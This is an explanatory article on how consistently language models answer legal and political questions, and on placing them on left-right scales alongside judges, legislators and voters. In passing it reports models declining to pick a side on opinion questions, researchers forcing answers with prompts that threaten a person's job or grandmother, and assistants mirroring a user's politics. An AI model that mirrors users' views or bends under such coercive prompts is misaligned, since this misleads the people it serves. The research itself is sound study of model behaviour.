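# Consistency of language model opinions on legal and political questions, and the reliability of placing models and people on one scale

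## How language models are asked for opinions and placed on a scale

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2023, researchers have been asking these models questions that political scientists normally ask people, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, how to vote on a bill in Congress, or which side should win a Supreme Court case. Many researchers then place the model on the same left-right scale as voters, legislators and judges, and report, for instance, that it is to the left of the average Democrat. Such a comparison means little if the model's answers depend on incidental details of how a question is asked, or if the scale measures something different in models than in people.

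### From a question to a row of answers

Researchers call each question, bill or case an *item*. They present it to a model in a *prompt*, the text that the model receives. A prompt usually contains the item and a list of permitted answers, and often a *role prompt*, which is an instruction to answer as someone in a particular role. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used three such prompts with 43 models. The prompt for survey questions began "Pretend you are a U.S. voter" and asked for a single word, "Support" or "Oppose". The prompt for bills told the model to act as a member of the House of Representatives and offered Yay, Nay and Abstain. The prompt for court cases told it to act as a Supreme Court judge and reply "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither".

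Researchers shorten court cases by different amounts to fit this format, so some versions are close to a policy question and others are closer to a law exam. *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* concerned pandemic limits on worship. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, turned it into a question for the general public, with a few lines of background and two options: states cannot prohibit in-person religious gatherings because of the First Amendment, or they can despite it. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, put the same question to language models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave models three paragraphs of facts about each case and a paragraph of the best arguments for each side, then asked which named party should prevail.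 The models reasoned at length, and a follow-up prompt extracted the winner.

Language models often decline to choose an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of 62 statements with no neutral option. Every model gave unusable answers to at least roughly a quarter of the statements, and some gave unusable answers to all of them. In a sample of these answers, nearly all included a line such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and most set out arguments for both sides. Researchers usually deal with this by using *forced choice*, a prompt that requires the model to pick one of the listed options. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had done so. They also tried it themselves with increasingly forceful prompts, starting with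 an instruction to answer only with the label and ending with a warning that otherwise the person asking would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

They object that if a model takes no side until someone forces it to, the side it then takes is poor evidence about the model. But justices have to vote too, and Xu and colleagues point out that some applications, such as tools that advise voters, need a model to work with fixed options. Still, a reluctant pick and a settled view look identical in the data. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives an idea of how much forced choices can hide. Its experiments gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends". When the prompt asked for preferences directly, the models chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

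Researchers also have to set the *temperature*. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the temperature determines how the program picks among them. At 1, the program picks a piece with a 70% probability about 70% of the time. At 0, it always picks the most probable piece. Aldahoul and colleagues chose 0 to get one steady answer per item. Xu and colleagues chose 1 and put each case to a model 30 times, five times with each of six templates. They treated the share of answers that favoured the Court's decision as the model's rate of support.

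Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model give the same answer on every call, but it does not guarantee this. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can only suggest possible causes, because companies keep the details of their systems private. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and a commercial service may spread the work over different machines on each call. Users cannot set the temperature of some models. OpenAI, for example, fixed it at 1 for its reasoning model o1.

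The answers then go into a table with one row for each respondent and one column for each item. In this made-up fragment, 1 stands for siding with the Supreme Court's majority and 0 for siding against it:

| Respondent | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Justice Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Member of the public | 1 | | | 0 |
| Model, answering as a voter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
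| Model, answering as a justice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Justices vote on nearly every case, but members of the public have no recorded answer for most cases because no survey can ask about all of them. A model can answer every case, once for each role the researcher assigns it, and its answers may differ between roles.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

In an invented case, a city forbids anyone to hand out leaflets within 30 feet of the door of a public building. Ruth Adler hands out leaflets outside the town hall calling for a rent freeze, and police fine her for it. She sues, arguing that the fine violates her freedom of speech. The city answers that it applies the rule to everyone, to keep doorways clear. The prompt gives two options for who should win, (A) Adler and (B) the city.

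If a researcher sends this text to a model 20 times and gets A every time, the model has perfect *stability*, meaning that it gives the same answer whenever it receives identical text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure stability as the share of responses that give the most common answer, so a model that answered A 14 times and B six times would have a stability of 70%.

Next the researcher replaces "Who should win?" with "Which party should prevail?" and the model picks B, again 20 times out of 20. Its answer is stable under each wording, but it fails on *paraphrase consistency*, which means giving the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Repeating either question alone would not have revealed this failure.

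*Framing* is a change in presentation that should not decide the answer, such as the order of the options, the role the model is given, or how sympathetic a party seems. Adler could be a retired nurse in one version and a habitual litigant in another. Changing the order of the options is a simple and very useful check. A model that always picks the first option would pass the tests of repetition and rewording, but its answers would contain no information about its views on free speech. Changes of role are harder to judge. A voter may think a law is foolish while a justice thinks it is constitutional, so a model that changes its answer with its role may be doing what the prompt requested. The change is a problem for a researcher who wants to describe the model apart from any role.

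*Coherence across cases* is whether a model's answers to different items follow one discernible principle or political direction. Suppose the model sides with Adler under every wording and framing, but sides with the city in a second case, where police in another city with the same rule have fined a man for leaflets against abortion. No principle of free speech supports both answers, since the rule and the conduct are the same and only the message differs. The answers do follow a political direction, because the model backed the left-wing leaflet and not the right-wing one. A lawyer would call this model inconsistent, even though its answers fit a left-right scale well. A model can also be coherent without being stable, since one that splits 11 to 9 on close cases can still lean the same way over several hundred of them.

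Most comparisons of models with survey data cannot detect whether a model's opinions are coherent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier work ignores correlations between answers to different survey questions. A model could match the public's percentages on every question while combining answers in a way that few people do.

### What a position on a scale is

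The techniques for placing people on a political scale come largely from the study of Congress. A statistical procedure works out who tends to vote with whom and positions legislators so that those with more similar voting records are closer together. Voteview's *About the project*, from a website that maps every recorded vote in congressional history, compares the result to a road map. Political scientists call a respondent's estimated position an *ideal point*. Researchers don't have to label the answers as left or right beforehand. Jessee and colleagues, for example, used their statistical model to infer the direction of each case from the pattern of votes. According to Voteview, the main dimension in congressional votes has been liberal versus conservative through most of American history.

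Some items locate a person on the scale better than others. In the survey by Jessee and colleagues, 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court in the Brooklyn worship case, so the answer gives a fair idea of where someone stands. On *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which concerned whether employers may fire workers for their sexual orientation, 83% of all respondents and 75% of Republicans said the law should forbid such firings, so the answer separates people much less.

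A position on a scale is a summary that leaves out a lot. Aldahoul and colleagues stress that a voter can land in the middle by holding moderate views, no views, or strong left-wing views on some subjects and strong right-wing views on others. Someone who answers at random will usually end up near the middle too, so a model that answers unreliably can look moderate.

There are two reasons to put models and people on the same scale. First, a model's score on a questionnaire has no meaning without something to compare it to. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" because it implies a distance from neutrality, and nobody has a good definition of neutral. A description such as "to the left of most Democrats in the House" has a definite meaning. Second, people ask models about politics, and it would be useful to know whose views the replies resemble.

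Jessee and colleagues explain the requirement with an analogy to exams. If two groups of students sat different exams, their grades cannot show which group is more able unless the exams were equally hard. So they gave the public "the same exam" as the justices by asking about the same cases. They acknowledge that the dimension behind the justices' votes may still differ from the one behind ordinary people's opinions. This concern is greater for language models, which differ more from both groups than the groups do from each other.

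### The human side of the comparison

Studies of models draw their human answers mainly from four collections:

- Supreme Court votes. Harold J. Spaeth set out some four decades ago to classify every justice's vote in argued cases, according to the Supreme Court Database's *The Collection*. The database now reaches back to 1791 and grows with each term.
- Congressional roll calls, the recorded votes of senators and representatives. Voteview publishes all of them with estimated positions, though Aldahoul and colleagues took theirs from the official congressional data.
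- The Cooperative Election Study, a national survey that a consortium of universities started in 2006 and the polling firm YouGov administers. It reaches more than 50,000 people around each federal election, and its questions include choices from congressional roll calls.
- The survey by Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, which covered 32 prominent Supreme Court cases in three waves, with 1,500 respondents in 2010, 2,000 in 2020 and 2,158 in 2021. It asked about the policy at stake in each case and left out the legal reasoning, which the researchers thought would mean nothing to most people.

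### In what sense a model has an opinion

Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as the fairly regular pattern of positions it expresses when queried repeatedly on political questions. Researchers can place this pattern in the same space as the positions of human politicians. The definition involves no claim about inner beliefs. Political scientists treat legislators in much the same way, since a roll call records how they voted but not what they believe.

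*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) argues that a language model can simulate many perspectives and is not an individual with values of its own. On this account, every prompt brings out one of those perspectives, and no prompt is neutral. To test this, the researchers gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT questionnaires about values after unrelated text, such as an encyclopedia paragraph on jazz or a chat about chess, and its expressed values shifted.

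Aldahoul and colleagues concede that a model lacks people's reasons for keeping their views consistent, including discomfort at contradiction, loyalty to a party and concern for their reputation. They write that a model has "a family of conditional response distributions" that varies with the role and the instructions, and they describe their estimates as holding only for the role in the prompt. A model's answers can also vary with the person asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measures mirroring, which is how far an assistant's stance moves with each step in the political identity that a user reveals. It separates this from refusing to give a view and from stating one side as if it were correct. A questionnaire that reveals nothing about the user's politics would miss mirroring.

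The objection is more serious the more a model's answers vary with the prompt. "The model's position" is harmless shorthand if the model gives nearly the same answers when asked to respond as a voter, when given no role, and after a paragraph on jazz. If its answers vary widely, they reflect the prompt as much as the model.

The best recent evidence that a model's answers reflect a single underlying view comes from outside politics. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains, with 16 prompts per case that asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to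 predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

So the newest models may be much less scattered than the ChatGPT of 2023. But the three domains were kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments, and each has facts for the model to be right or wrong about, unlike the question of whether Ruth Adler should win. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so separate runs can end in different beliefs. It is therefore unclear whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, which is the same in every conversation, to a persona the model adopts, or to a single conversation.

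## Asking the same legal question repeatedly

The simplest way to find out whether a model has a settled answer is to send it the same text again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this with 500 hard legal questions and knew of no earlier study of instability in models' answers to legal questions.

### Five hundred cases that divided judges

Their questions come from the federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the US Supreme Court, where three judges usually hear a case. They used only cases in which one judge dissented, since a 2–1 vote suggests a difficult question. They dropped very short opinions, which tend to be about simple procedural matters, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also dropped lawsuits under state law, because those laws differ from state to state.

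OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each case into five paragraphs, about 665 words on average. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told it to change the names of people and organisations, because the models they planned to test had almost certainly been trained on the original opinions. They also told it to argue both sides with equal strength and to give no hint of who had won.

Three models answered each question 20 times at temperature 0, with the other available settings chosen to reduce variation. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers included at least one for each party.

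| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Share unstable | Agreement with the real outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tried o1, whose fixed temperature of 1 ought to make it vary more. Because it was expensive, they gave it only 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%, with a margin of error of 12 points). They misread the statistic when they write that o1 is 96% likely to be more stable than GPT-4o. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time. That is decent evidence of a difference, but it doesn't give a 96% probability.

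The models' agreement with the courts was close to chance, as one would expect when the judges disagreed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But they calculate that margin as if all 10,000 answers from each model were independent, when they are 20 repeats of 500 questions. Counting by question, the margin is closer to four points, and no model is clearly different from chance. The models gave the same answer as each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Perhaps o1's summaries favored one side in some cases, or perhaps similar training makes the models favor the same side.

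The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, and the correlations between their stability scores were weak (0.12 to 0.18). All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were independent. Ten of the 24 were criminal cases, three concerned civil procedure, and the remaining 11 covered nine other areas, from bankruptcy to military law. This does not show that criminal law questions are especially unstable, because criminal appeals make up a large part of these courts' work. Comparing instability across areas would require the figures for all 500 questions.

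A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case on which all three models were unstable, Colorado had barred the use of criminal records to send advertisements to people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and a law firm and a treatment programme sued. The legal test is that a limit on commercial speech must go no further than the state's interest requires. The models found that the law passed this test when they sided with Colorado and failed it when they sided with the advertisers.

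Every case in this sample had divided real judges, and o1 had instructions to make the two sides equally strong, which pushed the questions even closer to a tie. The rates of inconsistency must therefore be higher than for ordinary legal questions. The companies have also since replaced all of the models.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains more fully than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could why a model at temperature 0 contradicts itself. It starts with the fact that rounding makes a total depend on the order of addition. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

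Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation between repeated answers comes from other people's requests. A commercial service processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip divides up its sums. Users cannot see how busy the service is, so the result looks random to them. The usual explanation had been that the parts of a chip finish at unpredictable moments and so add numbers in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that a chip repeating the same multiplication gets exactly the same result every time.

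The lab asked Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model writes. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses were identical.

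Rounding this small only matters when two candidate next words are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two texts differed from then on. Such near-ties are common in models that reason at length, and a long text has more places for one to occur. This fits the finding that models repeat themselves almost perfectly on short survey questions, which they answer in a word.

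Researchers can now avoid much of this variation if they run a model themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding repeatable output to a widely available program for running models. This slows the model down, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the Thinking Machines fix works only within one type of chip. Someone who rents a model from a company depends on how the company runs it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that when two hosts served the same open-weight model with the same prompts at the equivalent of temperature 0, the verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases (78%).

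If a model at temperature 0 sides with one party 14 times out of 20, that 70% depends partly on how busy the servers were, so it is not the probability the model assigns to that party. A researcher who wants to know how divided a model is should set the temperature above 0 and ask many times, which is also Yuan and colleagues' first recommendation. A perfect fix for the rounding would raise every stability score at temperature 0 to 100% without changing how divided the model is.

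### How many calls it takes to see a split

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use "unstable" to mean that 20 calls produced both answers. If a model picks one side with probability *p* on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance that *n* calls produce both answers is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Model picks its usual side | 5 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of the time | 0.41 | 0.88 | over 0.99 |
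| 95% of the time | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 99% of the time | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

So 20 calls miss more than a third of the questions on which a model changes its answer 5% of the time, and more than four fifths of those on which it does so 1% of the time. Detecting a question in the second group with 95% certainty takes about 300 calls. GPT-4o and Gemini, unlike Claude, had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just below 100%, which suggests that more calls would have revealed many more unstable questions for those two models.

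The stability score is biased upward. A model that answered by coin toss would average about 59% over 20 calls, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. On the Colorado case, GPT-4o scored 60%, Claude 55% and Gemini 50%, all consistent with a coin toss.

A better measure is the chance that two calls disagree. If *k* of *n* answers favour one side, the estimate is 2*k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)], which comes to 0.44 for a split of 14 to 6. On average, this estimate is the same however many calls the researcher makes. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' replies to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature 0. It gave more than one verdict on 20% of the prompts, but two runs on the same prompt disagreed only 6.4% of the time.

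### Newer models and other legal tasks

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) comes closest to repeating the experiment on newer systems. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 model set-ups on 15 split decisions, five each from the Blair-Stanek dataset, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They mainly studied how far a skilful advocate sways a model, but as a baseline they also had the models decide the cases repeatedly from the facts and the legal issue alone.

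Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time with a large reasoning budget and 95% with a small one. The figures were 93% and 89% for GPT-5.1, and 92% and 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two small models were far less consistent, at 72% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning and 71% for Magistral Small. These averages don't show how many questions got unstable answers. A score of 97% could come from a model whose answers vary slightly on every case, or from one that splits evenly on a single case and always gives the same answer on the other 14. Still, the strongest models of late 2025 gave inconsistent answers on close cases. For almost every model, reversing the order of the two sides changed the result more often than repeating the question did.

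Other legal tasks show the same pattern. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models each mark the same Thai bar exam essays three times at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 against itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice with identical settings. It found 78 issues the first time and 83 the second, and 63 matched.

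Overall accuracy can stay stable even when a model's answers to individual questions change. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of how well models classify the parts of a legal argument, reports accuracy between 73.7% and 75.6% across ten runs and calls the results highly reproducible. The overall accuracy was reproducible, but the figures don't show whether the model got the same items right each time.

A model's overall share of liberal votes, for example, may be stable enough to place it on a scale even if its answers to individual cases vary. If a model gives inconsistent answers on 43% of 500 cases and, at worst, splits evenly on each of those, its liberal share would still typically move by only about 1.5 percentage points between runs. With the 32 cases in the survey by Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, the same rate of inconsistency would move the share by about 6 points, enough to make two similar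 models hard to compare.

### Whether a changing answer is a fault

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, call different sentences for similar offenders a clear sign of unwarranted inequality, but add that inconsistency can occur without bias against anyone.

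*Caveat Lector* (2024), however, grants that identical questions should get identical answers, but points out that some legal questions allow several approaches, so more than one answer may be sound. Lawyers would differ on them too. The expert's finding that both of a model's contradictory answers were well reasoned supports the view that more than one answer may be sound.

The best-known defence of variation comes from Judge Newsom in *United States v. Deleon*, a 2024 robbery case before the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The sentence depended on whether a man who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The differences in wording alarmed him at first, but he came to see them as "a virtue rather than a vice", because ordinary people would also phrase their answers differently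 around a common core. A reply on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects that nobody has shown any basis for treating a model's answers as a broad survey of speakers, since each model is a single system with one set of training data.

Even if Newsom is right about word meanings, his argument doesn't extend to verdicts. The 30 model answers he collected agreed in substance, and he wrote that wildly different ones would have suggested a lack of confidence. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes that the Blair-Stanek questions require a model to account for every issue in a case, which is a different task from interpreting a phrase, and there the answers differ in substance.

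Variation in verdicts could still be useful if it showed how close a case is. A lawyer would learn something from hearing that a model sided with the state 12 times out of 20. But a lawyer who asks once gets a single well-argued conclusion, with no sign that the next call might reach the opposite one. Forecasting probabilities would be more direct. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) uses a model that assigns a probability to each of three outcomes of a civil case, and treats a case as hard when the probabilities are spread across the outcomes. This also allows comparisons between areas of law.

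The low correlations between the three models are evidence against treating a model's instability as a sign that the case is close. If a model wavered because the law was close, the others should have wavered on the same questions, and mostly they did not. I would not put too much weight on this, because all 500 cases are close by design and 20 calls give only a rough measure of stability, and both lower the correlations. The dataset also has no unanimous decisions for comparison. If models were much steadier on those, their wavering on the split cases would look more like a judgment about the law and less like noise.

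## Rewording political questions

A model can answer a question the same way every time, yet answer differently when someone rewords it. To measure this, researchers change the presentation of a political question but not its meaning, and count the answers that change. For example, the Political Compass Test includes the statement "The rich are too highly taxed", with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A researcher can ask for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", list the options in reverse, label them 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or translate everything into Spanish.

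### Counting changed answers

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which a model's answer changes between two versions of a question. It needs a baseline. If the model changes its answer on 10% of items when given identical text twice, a flip rate of 10% after rewording is no evidence that wording matters.

The flip rate also depends on how lopsided the answers are. Suppose a model says whether it supports 200 policies, under two wordings:

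| | Support, wording 2 | Oppose, wording 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support, wording 1 | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| Oppose, wording 1 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The answers match on 170 policies, so agreement is 85% and the flip rate is 15%. But a model that chose "support" at random 70% of the time would match itself on 58% of policies, choosing "support" twice on 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and "oppose" twice on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). *Cohen's kappa* is the agreement above chance divided by the most agreement above chance that is possible. Here it is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. If the model had supported 90% of the policies under both wordings, chance would produce 82% agreement, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.17.

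A similar gap appears in real data. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions as 1,000 invented people, three times each with identical prompts. About nine in ten answers on interest in politics matched. But the reliability score, which compares variation between calls with variation between the invented people, was only 0.645 because those people differed little in their interest. The score was 0.947 for personal responsibility to reduce climate change.

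Kappa, which Aldahoul and colleagues also use to compare a model's answers across roles and wordings, does not measure which way the answers change. In the table, the 15 flips each way cancel out, and the model supports 70% of policies under both wordings. If all 30 flips had gone from support to oppose, its support would have dropped to 55%, but kappa would have been slightly higher, at 0.69. A researcher who wants to place the model on a scale therefore needs the direction of the flips as well as their number.

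### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

Pollsters have long known about *response bias*, a tendency to answer by format, such as always agreeing or always picking the first option. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models for it with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers facts such as sex, health insurance and employment. Every model was substantially biased towards the answer labelled A, and small models were the most biased. Averaging the answers over the possible orders of the options cancels this bias. After averaging, models without further training as assistants were close to evenly split between the options on every question.

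This undercut earlier studies that had matched models to the demographic groups with the most similar survey answers. A model that splits its answers evenly will most resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever text it was trained on.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models share people's biases in answering surveys. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed in ways that are known to sway people, such as turning a neutral question into one that begins "Wouldn't you agree that". Others differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which people ignore. None of the nine models reacted as people do to all five biases in the study, and the typos changed the answers of all nine. Models trained further as chat assistants were less susceptible to the biased wordings than their base models, but more susceptible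 to the typos. Pollsters' knowledge of how wording affects people is therefore a poor guide to how it affects models.

Röttger and colleagues made a smaller change, keeping the 62 Political Compass statements the same and varying only the question before them, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", across ten versions. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B, a small French model, did so on 14. These figures count every statement with at least one contradiction among the ten wordings, so the flip rate between any two wordings would be lower. The changes in wording still moved each model's overall position further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart, although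 both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

The way Röttger and colleagues forced a choice also affected how often each model answered. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to at least 81% of the statements under every forceful prompt, while GPT-4 answered almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt threatened someone's job. Two models' scores may therefore be based on different sets of statements.

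### Three assumptions about a model's values

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions researchers make when they use surveys to judge which culture's values a model shares. *Stability*, in the paper's broad sense, means that the result is a property of the model and does not depend on how the researcher asks. *Extrapolability* means that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. *Steerability* means that a prompt can reliably get a model to answer as people from a particular culture do. The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, normally at temperature 0 with three runs of each question.

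To test stability, Khan and colleagues gave the models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. They reversed the direction of the scale and, separately, had the models reply with either a number or the full text of the option. They converted the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting shifts with the differences between 15 countries, whose average answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. The shifts were often larger than that standard deviation, but it is a small threshold. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model would pass 0.114 by moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. National averages also lie much closer together than individual people do. The result shows that the format can change which country a model seems to resemble, but not that the answers are random.

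They also tested values indirectly, with 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. They changed the method in four ways:

- rating two letters against each other or one at a time
- giving reasons before the rating or no reasons
- using a scale of four, five or six points
- answering as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach

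Each change produced statistically significant shifts on three to five of the six cultural dimensions. The shifts on the others could be due to chance, although some were not small.

The test of extrapolability used a 24-question survey that scores countries on the same six dimensions. The models answered it as people from 65 countries, with 13 countries for each model. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar scores, using all six dimensions and then every smaller combination. The groups based on only one or two dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. Real survey data from those countries had the same problem, so extrapolating from a few cultural dimensions is unreliable for people as well as models.

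To test steerability, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries, and measured how far their answers were from the national averages. The average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times that between two countries. After they tuned the prompt on half of the questions and the real answers to them, the ratio was still 1.94. Part of this gap may come from comparing single answers with averages. A typical French person would also be further from the French average than France is from Germany, because a person has to pick a whole number on a four-point scale, while an average can be 2.4. The drop in the ratio after tuning also shows how much the result depends on the prompt.

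In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a study by Mazeika and colleagues, who had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani lives. Khan and colleagues had the same model compare 11 countries in pairs on two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

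This rules out describing the forced answers as the model's settled valuation. The preference may still have been real, since a company may train its model to decline to rank human lives.

### One questionnaire in three languages

Translation changes a question's wording more than paraphrasing does, but it should still preserve the meaning. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times each. The test scores economic and social views separately. All five models were on the economic left in every language, but four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order between English and Spanish or French.

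They then checked whether language was really the cause. They reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by machine-translating it into German and back, and repeated the test. The table shows how far the economic score in Spanish was from the score in English:

| Model | Official wording | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −1.906 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | −1.031 |
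| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 | −1.562 |

With the official wording, GPT-3.5 looked clearly more right-wing in Spanish, but this difference disappeared after the rewording. The other four models looked more left-wing in Spanish after the rewording, but only Mistral Large had before. A researcher using only one version of the questionnaire would have reached a firm but wrong conclusion about at least three of the five models.

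The reworded English questionnaire probably explains much of the gap between the models' English and Spanish scores. Four models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right on it, which makes their Spanish scores look further left even if those scores barely changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not treat this shift as purely an effect of wording, because they collected the two sets of answers separately. Translating a statement into German and back can also change its meaning, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable.

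The difference between French and English for GPT-3.5 held up better, at +4.8 points on the economic scale with the official wording and +2.6 after rewording. Twelve of the 13 clearest differences between languages also remained after a fresh translation of the English questionnaire. So language does affect the results, but the size of its effect on a particular model is uncertain by a point or two.

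Very few answers can produce a shift of two points. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring from 372 sets of random answers and found that only 18 of the 62 statements count towards the economic score. Moving from one extreme to the other on one of these statements changes the score by 1.11 points on average, so two complete reversals could account for the apparent difference between GPT-3.5's Spanish and English scores.

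### Which changes matter most

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of seven kinds of prompt change on opinion questions and factual questions. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. They measured consistency as the average share of a question's versions that produce its most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changes.

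| What changes | Opinion questions | Factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the options | 0.328 | 0.485 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Labels of the options | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 |

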